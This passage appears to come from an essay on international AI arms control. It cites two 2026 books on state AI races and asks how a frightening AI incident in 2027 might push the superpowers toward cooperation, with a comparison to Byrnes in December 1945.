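Some writers would reject control even after a serious alarm. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why states are investing so much in it. A government that shares this premise will tend to see each new demonstration of AI's power as proof of what it would lose by stopping. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign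 of an arms control agreement between the superpowers.

An incident that frightened both governments could still push them toward cooperation or away from it, depending on what they had already prepared. Byrnes had no detailed plan to offer in December 1945. A government frightened by AI in 2027 would have the incident channel and perhaps some shared ways of testing models. It would have no inspectors and no agreed definition of a dangerous model, but it would already know how to use export controls.
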